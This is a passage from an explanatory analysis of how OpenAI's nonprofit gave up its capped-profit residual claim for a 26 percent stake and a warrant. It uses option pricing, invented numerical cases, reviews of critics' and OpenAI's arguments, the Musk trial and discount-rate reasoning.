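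The above-cap claim pays the same amount if *V* is the value of the whole company and *K* is the total of all the caps. If the caps total $5 trillion and the company is worth $6 trillion, investors and staff receive the first $5 trillion and the nonprofit gets the remaining $1 trillion. An option holder would instead pay $5 trillion for the company and gain the same $1 trillion.

An option can be valuable even when the asset is worth far less than the strike. Its holder gains from every dollar above the strike and loses nothing more however far the price falls below it, so a wider spread of outcomes makes the option worth more. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its price:

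*C* = *V* · N(*d*₁) − *K* · e^(−*rT*) · N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*/*K*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*), and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *C* is the value of the option today.
- *V* is the value of the asset today, here the whole company.
- *K* is the strike price, here the total cap.
- *T* is the number of years until the option pays.
- *r* is the risk-free rate, the yearly interest on safe government debt.
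- *σ* is volatility, the yearly standard deviation of the asset's returns.
- ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718.
- N(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*.

N(*d*₂) is the probability that the option pays, calculated as if the asset grew on average at only the risk-free rate. The second term multiplies that probability by the strike's present value. The first term is the present value of receiving the asset only if the option pays.

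The formula has no input for the company's expected growth rate. Black and Scholes could leave it out because a trader who sells an option can, in theory, cancel the risk by holding the right number of shares and continuously adjusting that number. The option's price must then equal the cost of this hedge, whatever anyone thinks of the company's prospects.

### An invented case

Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, the caps total $5 trillion, the claim pays in 15 years, and the risk-free rate is 4 percent. At a volatility of 60 percent, *d*₁ is 0.43 and *d*₂ is −1.89, so N(*d*₁) is 0.666 and N(*d*₂) is 0.029. The first term is $333 billion. The present value of the caps is $2,744 billion, so the second term is $80 billion. The claim is worth the difference, $253 billion. The next table repeats the calculation at other volatilities. Its middle columns use the formula's hypothetical assumption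 that the company's value grows by an average of 4 percent a year.

| Volatility | Median company value in year 15 | Chance the claim pays | Average company value if it pays | Claim today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $274 billion | 3.0% | $11 trillion | $103 billion |
| 60% | $61 billion | 2.9% | $21 trillion | $253 billion |
| 80% | $7.5 billion | 1.8% | $43 trillion | $371 billion |

The claim is worth 21, 51 or 74 percent of the company, depending on the volatility assumed. Between volatility of 40 and 60 percent, each extra percentage point adds about $7.5 billion to the claim, or 1.5 percent of the company's value.

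In this example, higher volatility raises the claim's value by making the rare successes larger, not by making the claim more likely to pay. At 80 percent volatility, more than two-thirds of the claim's value comes from outcomes in which OpenAI is worth over $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's present output. Half of the time, the company is worth less than $7.5 billion. Someone who expects either transformative AI or near-total failure might accept 80 percent, but it is inconsistent with thinking that OpenAI will probably end up as a large, ordinary technology company.

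A growing cap can take away most of the claim's value. If the $5 trillion cap grows by 20 percent a year, it reaches $77 trillion in year 15. The claim's value then falls to $3 billion at 40 percent volatility, $69 billion at 60 percent and $213 billion at 80 percent. With a fixed cap, a longer wait always raises the claim's value in the formula, because the cap shrinks in today's money. When the cap grows by 20 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, a longer wait raises the value in the long run only if volatility is above about 53 percent. Below that, the value eventually falls toward zero.

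The table applies the same formula to the totals from the Musk case, with the $500 billion company value, 15 years and 4 percent unchanged. The claim's value is in billions of dollars.

| Caps | Total in year 15 | 40% volatility | 60% volatility | 80% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion, no growth | $275 billion | 394 | 438 | 468 |
| Only Microsoft's $60 billion grows | $1.14 trillion | 256 | 363 | 432 |
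| Every cap grows | $4.2 trillion | 117 | 266 | 379 |

At 40 percent volatility, the claim is worth 23 percent of the company if every cap grew and 79 percent if none did. OpenAI could settle whether the caps grew by publishing a few clauses of its old contracts. Volatility matters less when the caps are low, because the claim then pays out in many ordinary outcomes as well as exceptional ones.

### Where the assumptions fail

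At 60 percent volatility, a trader who had sold the nonprofit's claim would need to hold $333 billion of OpenAI, two-thirds of the company, to hedge the risk, and then buy or sell more each time its value changed. Nobody could do this with a private company whose shares trade only occasionally. Without the hedge, no trader can profit by correcting a wrong price, so the formula gives a benchmark price that buyers don't have to accept.

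Weaker arguments still show that the claim can't be worth more than the whole company, or less than the company's value minus the present value of the caps. In the invented case, these limits allow any value from zero to $500 billion. With caps fixed at $275 billion for 15 years, the lower limit is $349 billion, because $151 billion in government bonds would be enough to pay every capped holder in full. That calculation doesn't require an estimate of volatility, but it assumes that the caps don't grow and the holders wait to be paid.

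The $500 billion figure is also doubtful, because it was the price of a company about to remove its caps, and the formula requires the value with the caps in force. If the capped company would have been worth only $250 billion because it couldn't raise enough money, the hypothetical claim falls from $253 billion to $99 billion at 60 percent volatility. The formula doesn't determine how much of the other $250 billion the nonprofit should have received for agreeing to remove the caps.

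Volatility is harder to estimate than any other input. OpenAI had no daily share price, so a valuer would have used the volatility of listed technology companies. Their past returns cover years without transformative AI. A valuer could also infer a forecast of volatility from the prices of options on their shares, but those options seldom run for more than about three years. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives valuers a closer comparison, but it has the same limit.

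Volatility is also unlikely to stay the same for 15 years, since companies usually become steadier as they grow. If OpenAI's volatility were 80 percent for five years and 30 percent for the next ten, the equivalent constant rate to use in the formula would be 52 percent. The hypothetical claim would then be worth $196 billion, just over half its value at a constant 80 percent.

Black and Scholes also assumed that prices move in small steps, but a technical breakthrough could multiply the company's value in a week. Suppose a valuer measures 30 percent volatility over several quiet years, which gives the claim a value of $38 billion. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that a breakthrough makes the company worth $20 trillion in year 15. The claim would then pay $15 trillion, and that possibility alone is worth $165 billion today at the risk-free rate. The volatility measured in the quiet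 years would not reflect it. Later economists extended the formula to allow for jumps, but the valuer still has to guess their probability and size, as in the scenario method.

The strike price would also have kept changing. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to keep bringing in investors, and under the old structure each would have negotiated a new cap. Raising $100 billion with returns capped at six times the investment would add $600 billion to the total. Even if $1 trillion in new caps brought no lasting increase in the company's value, the invented claim would fall by only $15 billion at 60 percent volatility, because most of its value comes from outcomes far above any likely total. Each new investor matters more at lower volatility, or with caps as low as the reported ones.

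An ordinary option has a set date, but OpenAI had not promised to distribute profits by 2040 or at any other time. The staff vehicle's contract, Aestas, LLC (2023), warned the vehicle's members that the company "may never make a profit" and could reinvest all its cash flow in research without any obligation to them. If the claim pays after 30 years instead of 15, its value in the invented case rises from $253 billion to $416 billion, which is strange for a charity that wants to fund medical research now. The value rises because the case assumes that the company reinvests everything at a fair return and that nobody ahead of the nonprofit is paid for waiting. Microsoft's 20 percent increases look like compensation for waiting, and they came at the nonprofit's expense.

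Early payments to investors would also hurt the nonprofit. In the invented case at 60 percent volatility, paying them $1 billion today lowers the claim's value by about $650 million, because the payment removes money that might have grown many times over and reduces the distant cap by only $1 billion. An option holder normally has no say over such payments, but the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and under the 2019 rules only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. A buyer without those powers should have paid less for the claim.

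### The method appraisers use for private companies

Appraisers already apply the formula to companies whose shares do not trade freely. American start-ups often commission such a valuation because tax rules require them to justify the exercise price of staff stock options. The appraiser lists the company values at which the division of money changes, such as the point where senior investors have been repaid, then values a call option with its strike at each of these breakpoints. The difference in value between two neighboring options is the value of the money between their breakpoints, and the appraiser assigns it to whoever is entitled to that money.

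In the next example, also invented, the first $100 billion goes to early investors, the next $900 billion to later investors and staff, and everything above $1 trillion to the nonprofit. The company is again worth $500 billion, and the other inputs are unchanged.

| Holder | Value at 40% volatility, $ billion | Value at 60% volatility, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Early investors | 48 | 32 |
| Later investors and staff | 182 | 97 |
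| The nonprofit | 270 | 372 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

A series of options with different strikes can handle a long list of caps in a strict order, which one option with one strike can't do. It also stops the appraiser from counting the same dollar twice or valuing a capped interest as if it were an ordinary share. But the appraiser still has to choose the volatility, and a higher assumed volatility moves value from the capped holders to the nonprofit.

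Often the appraiser doesn't know the company's total value either and works backward from the latest funding round, as Gornall and Strebulaev did for the unicorns they studied. Suppose investors' prices put the middle group's interests at $97 billion. At 60 percent volatility, that implies a company worth $500 billion and a nonprofit claim worth $372 billion. At 40 percent, it implies a company worth $210 billion and a claim worth $73 billion. Both valuations match the market price exactly, but the nonprofit's claim is worth about five times as much at the higher volatility.

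For OpenAI, working backward from the price investors paid has another flaw. Investors in 2025 were paying for uncapped shares, so an appraiser who entered the old caps would be applying the terms of capped shares to the price of uncapped ones. The error could be large, because under the reported caps, all the capped investors together could receive at most $275 billion unless the caps grew.

Some appraisers combine option pricing with scenarios. They might give transformative AI its own scenario, with the caps and company value that would apply in it, and use option pricing for ordinary outcomes, with a volatility taken from ordinary companies. This suits the nonprofit's claim better than a single volatility of 60 or 80 percent, because critics can see how much of the value depends on the transformative scenario and argue about its probability directly. A single volatility figure includes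 the same judgment, but few directors would recognize it there.

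## The 26 percent stake and the warrant compared with the old claim

In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged a claim that would pay only if the company was very successful for one that pays in almost every outcome. Its 26 percent stake has value as long as the company does, but above a certain company value the old claim would have paid more. That threshold depends on how the old profit caps grew and how many shares the warrant delivers, and OpenAI has published neither.

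### How later funding rounds dilute the shares

When the company sells new shares to others, the Foundation's percentage falls. If the $122 billion round of March 2026 consisted entirely of new shares, sold at a price that valued the company at $852 billion including the new cash, the Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26 percent to 22.3 percent.

The Foundation would not have lost any money in that round. Before the sale it owned 26 percent of a $730 billion company, and afterward it owned 22.3 percent of an $852 billion company. Both stakes are worth $190 billion. Dilution costs the Foundation money when the company sells shares for less than they are worth, or pays its staff in shares and gets too little work in return. If stock pay shrinks the Foundation's percentage by 2 percent a year, 26 percent becomes 19 percent after 15 years, and a valuer has to count that pay as a cost,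 just like salaries.

Dilution also makes the warrant's condition harder to meet, because the condition depends on the price per share. In October 2025, a tenfold increase in the share price required the company to be worth $5 trillion. On the assumptions above, the March round increased the number of shares by 17 percent, so reaching the same share price now requires the company to be worth about $5.8 trillion.

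### On one date, or at any time in 15 years

OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years." Critics have read the timing differently. Not For Private Gain wrote "within 15 years," and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote "over 15 years."

The warrant's payout depends on whether the share price only has to reach the threshold at some point or has to be above it in year 15. Suppose the price reaches twelve times its starting level in year 9, then falls to six times by year 15. The Foundation gets its shares in year 9 under the first condition, but gets nothing from the warrant under the second.

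In its short explanation of how warrants work, OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity the further the price exceeds a set price "at expiration (15 years)," which favors the single date. OpenAI also describes a warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, which is worth less than a promise of free shares. Suppose the warrant covers 100 shares at $10 each, and the share price today is $1. If the price ends at $10.01, the right to buy is worth $1 in total, while 100 free shares would be worth $1,001. If it ends at $100, the right to buy is worth $9,000, and OpenAI could settle it by handing over 90 shares without asking for cash.

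OpenAI did not disclose the number of shares at closing. Not For Private Gain asked it to publish the warrant's financial terms immediately. In June 2026 the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The public version of a prospectus normally describes outstanding warrants, so the terms may become public before the company lists its shares.

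### What a share delivered at ten times the price is worth

In the simplest version, the Foundation gets one free share in year 15 if the price is then more than ten times today's, and nothing otherwise. In the Black-Scholes model, this promise is worth today's share price multiplied by N(*d*₁), the first term of the option formula. The inputs are a risk-free rate of 4 percent, a term of 15 years, and a threshold of ten times today's price.

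| Volatility | Chance of delivery in the model | Average price if delivered | Free share in year 15 | Right to buy at the tenfold price | Free share as soon as the price reaches tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0% | 22 times today's | 37% | 21% | 50% |
| 60% | 2.9% | 42 times today's | 67% | 51% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 86 times today's | 84% | 74% | 93% |

The last three columns are percentages of a share's price today.

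The warrant is worth about two-thirds of a share, despite having only a 3 percent chance of paying, because the Foundation would receive a share at whatever price it had then reached. At 60 percent volatility, that price averages 42 times today's in the cases where the Foundation gets the share. Discounting for 15 years at 4 percent multiplies it by 0.549, and 0.029 × 42 × 0.549 is about 0.67. An ordinary share also gets two-thirds of its value from the same 2.9 percent chance of reaching such prices, so the warrant is worth only a third less.

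The chance in the table is a risk-neutral probability, not a forecast, and it assumes that the price grows by an average of only 4 percent a year. If expected growth is instead 12 percent a year, the chance of delivery is about 14 percent at 40 percent volatility, 8 percent at 60 percent, and 4 percent at 80 percent. A director would be badly wrong to value the warrant at 3 percent of a share because it has a 3 percent chance of delivery, or to expect it to pay because it is worth 67 percent of a share.

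Reading "after" as "within" adds 9 to 13 percentage points to the value of a free share. Whether the warrant gives free shares or a right to buy them affects the value about as much. At 40 percent volatility, the right to buy a share is worth little more than half as much as a free share. The number of shares has a larger effect than either, since doubling it doubles the value.

### The $26.8 billion in the tax filing

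Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times account of the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares. The 26 percent stake that OpenAI announced in October did not include those rights.

If the equity was still exactly 26 percent of the company, its $140.2 billion value implies that the company was worth $539 billion. Investors in the March 2026 round priced the older shares about 35 percent higher than that.

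The "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares" are probably the warrant. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the same filing by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the $167 billion total as equity, warrants and other assets. The $26.8 billion could be an estimate of what the warrant was worth, which is how accountants usually treat such a contract. Or it could be the current price of all the shares the warrant covers, as if the Foundation already had them, which is closer to the literal wording.

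The next table shows what each reading implies, based on the values above and assuming the 15 years start at the end of 2025.

| What $26.8 billion measures | Implied | 40% volatility | 60% volatility | 80% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warrant's value, if it gives free shares | Number of shares, as % of the company's | 13% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| The warrant's value, if it is a right to buy | Number of shares, as % of the company's | 24% | 9.8% | 6.7% |
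| The price of the shares it covers | Warrant's value as a right to buy | $5.5 billion | $13.6 billion | $19.9 billion |

On the last reading, the warrant covers about 5 percent of the company at any volatility. So the filing is consistent with a warrant for about 5 percent of the company or for almost 25 percent. An accountant's note explaining the method and the volatility would narrow the possibilities a great deal without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

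The filing also doesn't help readers judge whether the exchange was fair, because it values only what the Foundation received. A charity could give up a $300 billion claim for $167 billion of shares and warrants and still be the largest in the country.

### What each claim pays

The table below compares the payoffs in year 15. The evidence in the Musk case leads to three possible totals for the caps, depending on which caps grew by 20 percent a year, and the table uses these totals for the old claim. The table leaves out the nonprofit's own small capped stake, which could add at most $6 billion, or $94 billion if every cap grew.

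The new claim is 26 percent of the company plus a hypothetical warrant that pays 10 percent of any company value above $5 trillion. A warrant of about this size would cost $26.8 billion at 60 percent volatility. As a shareholder, the Foundation bears 26 percent of the warrant's cost, so its net gain from the warrant is 7.4 percent of the value above $5 trillion. The table assumes no dilution and the same company value under both claims. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

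| Company value in year 15 | New claim | Old claim, caps of $275 billion | Old claim, caps of $1.14 trillion | Old claim, caps of $4.24 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 78 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 130 | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 725 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 520 | 1,725 | 860 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1,300 | 4,725 | 3,860 | 760 |
| 10,000 | 2,970 | 9,725 | 8,860 | 5,760 |
| 50,000 | 16,330 | 49,725 | 48,860 | 45,760 |

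The old claim is worth more than the new one above a company value of about $370 billion if no cap grew, $1.5 trillion if only Microsoft's largest cap grew, and $5.8 trillion if every cap grew. With fixed caps, the nonprofit gave up money in outcomes that investors already considered ordinary in 2025. If every cap grew, it gained unless the company became more than eleven times as valuable.

In the highest row, the old claim pays roughly three times as much regardless of what happened to the caps. A larger warrant could not have closed that gap. For the Foundation to do as well at a company value of $50 trillion, the warrant would have to pay 98 percent of all value above $5 trillion in the last column and more than 100 percent in the other two. Transformer presented the warrant as OpenAI's reply to the charge that the charity was selling its claim on AGI too cheaply. In this example, the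 warrant raises the Foundation's share of the company from 26 to about 33 percent, but the old claim gave it over 90 percent.

These payoffs don't account for how likely each row is. The old claim's option values do, so they can be compared with the package the nonprofit received. That package was worth about $157 billion at closing, counting the warrant at the filing's full $26.8 billion. This is a high estimate because it ignores the part of the warrant's cost that falls on the Foundation's own shares. The table shows the nonprofit's gain or loss from the exchange in billions of dollars, again for a company worth $500 billion with or without its caps.

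| Caps | 40% volatility | 60% volatility | 80% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion, no growth | −237 | −281 | −311 |
| Only Microsoft's $60 billion grows | −99 | −206 | −275 |
| Every cap grows | +40 | −109 | −222 |

The nonprofit comes out ahead in one of the nine cases. Anyone who defends the exchange on financial grounds therefore has to reject one of the inputs. The most doubtful input is the assumption that the company would have been worth $500 billion with the caps still in place.

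### The case that the nonprofit was underpaid

The strongest statement of this view is Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He cites an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old caps totaled only about $272 billion, close to the $275 billion later disclosed in court. On that estimate, the nonprofit was owed more than half of OpenAI's value at any valuation above $544 billion, even without transformative AI. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI was reportedly aiming to list at $1 trillion, where the nonprofit's share would have been 73 percent.

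He then argues that the upside makes the claim worth even more, because most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from futures in which its profits exceed $1 trillion. He does not rely on extreme forecasts for this, and he calls one calculation that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it builds AGI "deeply silly." He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly over $500 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones.

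The loss exceeds $250 billion in three of the nine cases in the last table: with fixed caps at 60 or 80 percent volatility, and at 80 percent if only Microsoft's cap grew. A company worth $500 billion can't produce a loss of more than $500 billion, so that figure requires a valuation around the $1 trillion listing price. His lower estimate is therefore defensible but toward the high end, and he himself thought Levine's total was too low and that later investors' money had to be added. His case would be much weaker if every cap grew by 20 percent a year.

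His best argument, which doesn't depend on any of these numbers, grants that new investors might have refused capped returns but asks why anyone had to remove the caps on money that earlier investors had already paid in. Suppose new investors had bought an uncapped 20 percent of the company (an invented figure), while everyone else kept caps totaling $275 billion. If the company were later worth $2 trillion, the new investors would get $400 billion, the capped holders $275 billion, and the nonprofit the remaining $1,325 billion. At the same company value, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth $520 billion.

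Some recent investors could have demanded their money back if the restructuring failed. Mowshowitz thought this threat was empty because people who had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to ask for a refund at $500 billion. His argument persuasively explains why the early-2025 shareholders would stay, but it doesn't address Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed and which had no reason to give it for nothing. He concedes that OpenAI may already have put itself in a "stranglehold." If so, some of the nonprofit's loss resulted from contracts that its own board had approved years earlier.

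Not For Private Gain was more cautious. It said the shares and the warrant together were unlikely to come close to the expected value of the old stake and the above-cap profits, though it would be pleased if they did. It was written without knowledge of the warrant's terms or the current caps. The court evidence and the tax filing have since provided rough figures for both, and on most assumptions these support its doubt.

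Public Citizen sent its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* in September 2025, when OpenAI had promised only a stake above $100 billion. The letter proposed a different measure, under which the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth if the caps stayed. It attributed much of the rise in OpenAI's valuation, from $86 billion to $500 billion in under two years, to the expected change in structure.

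This measure is easy to state and avoids the option formula, but it would give investors no financial reason to agree. If removing the caps adds $200 billion and the nonprofit takes all of it, the other holders gain nothing. A willing buyer and seller would normally split such a gain, so Public Citizen's minimum looks more like the most the nonprofit could have bargained for on top of its old claim. It is still a useful reminder that the charity could sell its consent as well as its claim.

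Public Citizen also wanted the payment to go to independent charities, whatever its size. It considered the nonprofit subordinate to the business, and thought that a nonprofit which both controlled the company and was one of its largest shareholders would be accountable to almost no one. Paying independent charities instead would leave the price of the claim unchanged but let them decide whether to sell the shares, which they could do without worrying about the effect on the company's reputation.

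### The case that removing the caps enlarged the company

OpenAI's defense is that 26 percent of a company that can raise money freely is worth more than a larger claim on one that can't. Taylor made this argument when the deal closed, writing that the nonprofit's shares would gain value as the business did better and that the nonprofit would spend the money on philanthropy (Nolan, 2025). At the Musk trial, he testified that the new structure could attract a broad range of investment, which he said "significantly derisks" the mission, according to Luciano-Adams.

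We can use the option formula to find how much larger the company would have to be for the old claim to match the new package's value of $157 billion. At 60 percent volatility, the two are equal at the following capped company values:

| Caps | Capped company's value at which the exchange is even | Value that removing the caps must have added |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion, no growth | $200 billion | $300 billion |
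| Only Microsoft's $60 billion grows | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Every cap grows | $335 billion | $165 billion |

The exchange was good for the nonprofit if removing the caps accounted for at least 60, 50 or 33 percent of the company's value, depending on how the caps grew. That would be a large effect for a change in the legal form of the shares. OpenAI's revenue rose about 3.5 times between 2024 and 2025, while its valuation rose 3.2 times between October 2024 and October 2025, so ordinary growth is enough to explain the rise in valuation. But investors knew throughout that year that the caps would probably be removed, and their money paid for the computing power that produced the revenue.

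A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments and no way to fund them could lose much more than 60 percent of its value. OpenAI's case is strong if the only alternative in October 2025 was to keep every cap and lose the new money, but much weaker if the alternative was Mowshowitz's, with new investors buying uncapped shares and old ones keeping their caps. The dispute is therefore mostly about what would have happened without this deal, and the valuation can only show how much the answer matters.

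The more value the removal of the caps created, the less the old claim was worth, which supports OpenAI's argument. But the nonprofit's consent was also worth more to everyone else, which supports Public Citizen's. If the capped company was worth $200 billion, the nonprofit received a package equal in value to its old claim and none of the $300 billion that its consent made possible.

Another advantage of shares is that the Foundation can sell them. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Taylor testified that being able to sell equity let it finance work such as Alzheimer's research, according to Lopatto (2026), a reporter who covered the trial. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, and IT之家 reported in December 2026 that it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The old claim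 might have paid nothing for decades. A charity that wants to fund medicine now can reasonably accept a lower expected value in return for money it can spend. However, the Foundation could also have raised money by selling part of the old claim, if anyone had been willing to buy it.

OpenAI also describes the Foundation as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. At closing, Microsoft's 27 percent stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's 26 percent. If neither sold any shares, the Foundation would overtake Microsoft with the invented warrant when the company was worth about $5.5 trillion. The old claim would have made the nonprofit the largest beneficiary at a much lower value unless all the caps grew.

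### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance for outsiders to learn how the parties arrived at 26 percent. It revealed the caps, but very little about the bargaining. In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the deal followed substantial negotiations with both attorneys general, who had spent over a year on their review. The changes OpenAI listed concern the nonprofit's control and continued dealings with the two offices, and it mentioned no change in price. OpenAI also called the states' decision an approval, although both had formally agreed only not to object.

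Neither side had much reason to dispute the nonprofit's percentage at trial. Musk's damages expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the company's current value by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion of that share he credited to Musk's contributions. His estimate of the amount due from OpenAI was $65.5 billion to $109.43 billion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). If he started from a stake of $130 billion, he credited Musk with 50 to 84 percent of it. This method takes the nonprofit's share as given, so it can't show whether the share should have been larger. Musk also wanted the nonprofit, at first, to pay the money to him.

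On April 7, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed course. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he asked the court to return the defendants' gains to the nonprofit and undo the recapitalization. He described his purpose as preventing "the subordination of a public charity" to private interests. OpenAI objected that he had offered no evidence to support this request and had not tried to stop the deal before it closed, and that the judge had ruled in May 2025 that he could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. His lawyer had told the judge in March that he would not go into the terms of the recapitalization in much detail.

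Even Musk's nonprofit expert, Schizer, was an uncertain witness on the price. He testified at trial that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both 2023 and 2025, but OpenAI quoted his earlier deposition, in which he said that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself," but earlier restructurings. Both statements could be true if he thought the 2023 agreement with Microsoft had caused most of the loss. That would also fit the numbers, because the 2023 agreement contained the $60 billion cap that grew by 20 percent a year. A court that looked only at October 2025 would have treated this growth as part of what the nonprofit already owed.

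On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust" and planned to appeal, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court heard evidence on whether 26 percent and a warrant were enough. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

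## How the discount rate divides the value

The capped investors would probably have collected years before the nonprofit, although the option values of the old claim were calculated as if everyone would collect in the same year. Discounting reduces later payments more, so the discount rate affects how the company's value is divided as well as how large it is.

Suppose a company will certainly pay its investors $100 in year 5 and a charity $100 in year 15.

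| Discount rate | Investors' $100 today | Charity's $100 today | Charity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $78.35 | $48.10 | 38% |
| 10% | $62.09 | $23.94 | 28% |
| 25% | $32.77 | $3.52 | 10% |

The charity's share is 1/(1 + (1 + *r*)^10), where *r* is the discount rate and 10 is the number of years between the payments. If both payments came 20 years later, they would be worth much less today, but the charity's share would not change.

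The old profit caps produce the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose OpenAI paid out $55 billion a year from year 6 to year 30 and the caps stayed at the reported total of $275 billion. The capped holders would receive the first five payments, and the nonprofit would receive the other 20, or 80 percent of the money. The nonprofit's payments would make up 69 percent of the present value at a discount rate of 5 percent, 58 percent at 10 percent, and 33 percent at 25 percent.

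Ordinary shares all receive their dividends on the same day, so a 26 percent stake is worth 26 percent of the company at any discount rate. In this example, an adviser would have to discount at about 31 percent a year to conclude that the old claim was worth no more than the 26 percent stake.

If the caps grow, a delay costs the nonprofit even more. Microsoft's $60 billion cap was to rise by 20 percent a year, so at any discount rate below 20 percent, a delay raises the present value of the full cap. At 10 percent, a ten-year delay raises it from $60 billion to $143 billion.

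### Where discount rates come from

For a large company, valuers usually start with the capital asset pricing model, which economists developed in the 1960s. An investor who owns 500 companies hardly notices when one of them fails because of a bad product, so the model offers no extra return for that kind of risk. It rewards only the risk that a company will do badly when most other investments do too:

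*r* = *r*_f + *β*(*r*_m − *r*_f)

Here *r*_f is the return on safe government debt, *r*_m is the expected return on the stock market, and *β* (beta) measures how strongly the company's value moves with the market. With a safe rate of 4 percent, an expected market return of 9 percent and a beta of 1.2, the discount rate is 10 percent. That is close to the 9.74 percent Damodaran used for Anthropic.

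As with volatility, an adviser would have had to estimate OpenAI's beta from listed technology companies. Raising beta from 1.0 to 1.6 increases the discount rate from 9 to 12 percent and cuts the charity's share in the two-payment example from 30 to 24 percent.

Each group of owners also has its own beta, different from the company's. In the earlier Black-Scholes example at 60 percent volatility, a 1 percent rise in the company's value adds 1.3 percent to the charity's above-cap claim but only 0.7 percent to the capped interests. If the company's discount rate is 10 percent, the rate should be about 12 percent for the charity's claim and about 8 percent for the capped interests. If the two $100 payments carried those risks, the charity's share would be 21 percent instead of 28. A higher rate for the charity is therefore justified up to a point, because the charity is paid last and bears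 more risk.

Venture investors use much higher rates. They commonly ask for 30 to 60 percent a year from a young company and 20 to 35 percent from one that is close to going public, although venture funds as a group earn far less than that. The rates are higher partly to compensate investors for holding shares that are hard to sell and for their own work. Much of the remaining difference is an allowance for failure, because investors usually discount the founders' forecast of what happens if the company succeeds.

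If *k* is the return investors really expect and *q* is the yearly chance that the company fails and pays nothing, the rate to apply to the success forecast is *R*, where

1 + *R* = (1 + *k*)/(1 − *q*).

With an expected return of 12 percent and a 20 percent yearly chance of failure, *R* is 1.12/0.8 − 1, or 40 percent.

### Counting the same risk twice

A 40 percent discount rate works if the forecast leaves out the chance that the company fails. Suppose a charity will receive $1 trillion in year 15 if a company survives, and the company has a 20 percent chance of failing each year. Discounting the $1 trillion at 40 percent gives $6.4 billion. The valuer can instead multiply the $1 trillion by the 3.5 percent chance that the company survives all 15 years, which gives an expected payment of $35.2 billion. Discounting that at 12 percent also gives $6.4 billion.

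Applying the 40 percent rate to the $35.2 billion is a mistake because it counts the risk of failure twice, once in the probability and again in the rate. It makes the claim appear to be worth $226 million, one twenty-eighth of the correct figure. The same mistake makes a payment due to investors in year 5 appear to be worth a third of its correct value. An adviser who made the mistake for every claim would therefore shrink the charity's claim about nine times as much as the investors', and so lower the charity's share of the company.

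A venture rate can also mislead when it is used only once, because using it means assuming the same level of danger every year. If the company is out of danger after year 5, its chance of surviving to year 15 is 33 percent, and the charity's claim is worth $60 billion rather than $6.4 billion. A company that builds transformative AI and keeps the profits probably no longer faces the risks of a start-up with one unproven product, though it may face many others.

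Option pricing avoids double counting by discounting a very risky claim at the rate for government debt, which can look wrong at first. Suppose a company is worth $100 today. In a year it will be worth $150 with a 60 percent chance and $75 with a 40 percent chance, an average of $120. A charity owns all value above $120, so it gets $30 in the good case and nothing in the bad one. The rate on government debt is 4 percent.

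An investor can copy the charity's claim by buying 40 percent of the company for $40, borrowing $28.85 of that. In the good case the shares are worth $60 and the loan repayment is $30, which leaves $30. In the bad case the shares are worth $30, which is just enough to repay the loan. The investor puts in $11.15 of their own money, so the charity's claim should be worth $11.15 as well.

A valuer can reach $11.15 in two ways. The first is to use the chance of the good case that would make the whole company worth $100 at a 4 percent discount rate. That chance is 38.7 percent, and 0.387 × $30/1.04 is $11.15. The second is to keep the real 60 percent chance and discount at 61.4 percent, a rate nobody could have guessed without already knowing the answer. The table gives the claim's value under every combination of chance and discount rate, including the 20 percent return expected on the company's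 shares.

| Discount rate | Real chance, 60% | Adjusted chance, 38.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $17.31 | $11.15 |
| 20% | $15.00 | $9.67 |
| 61.4% | $11.15 | $7.19 |

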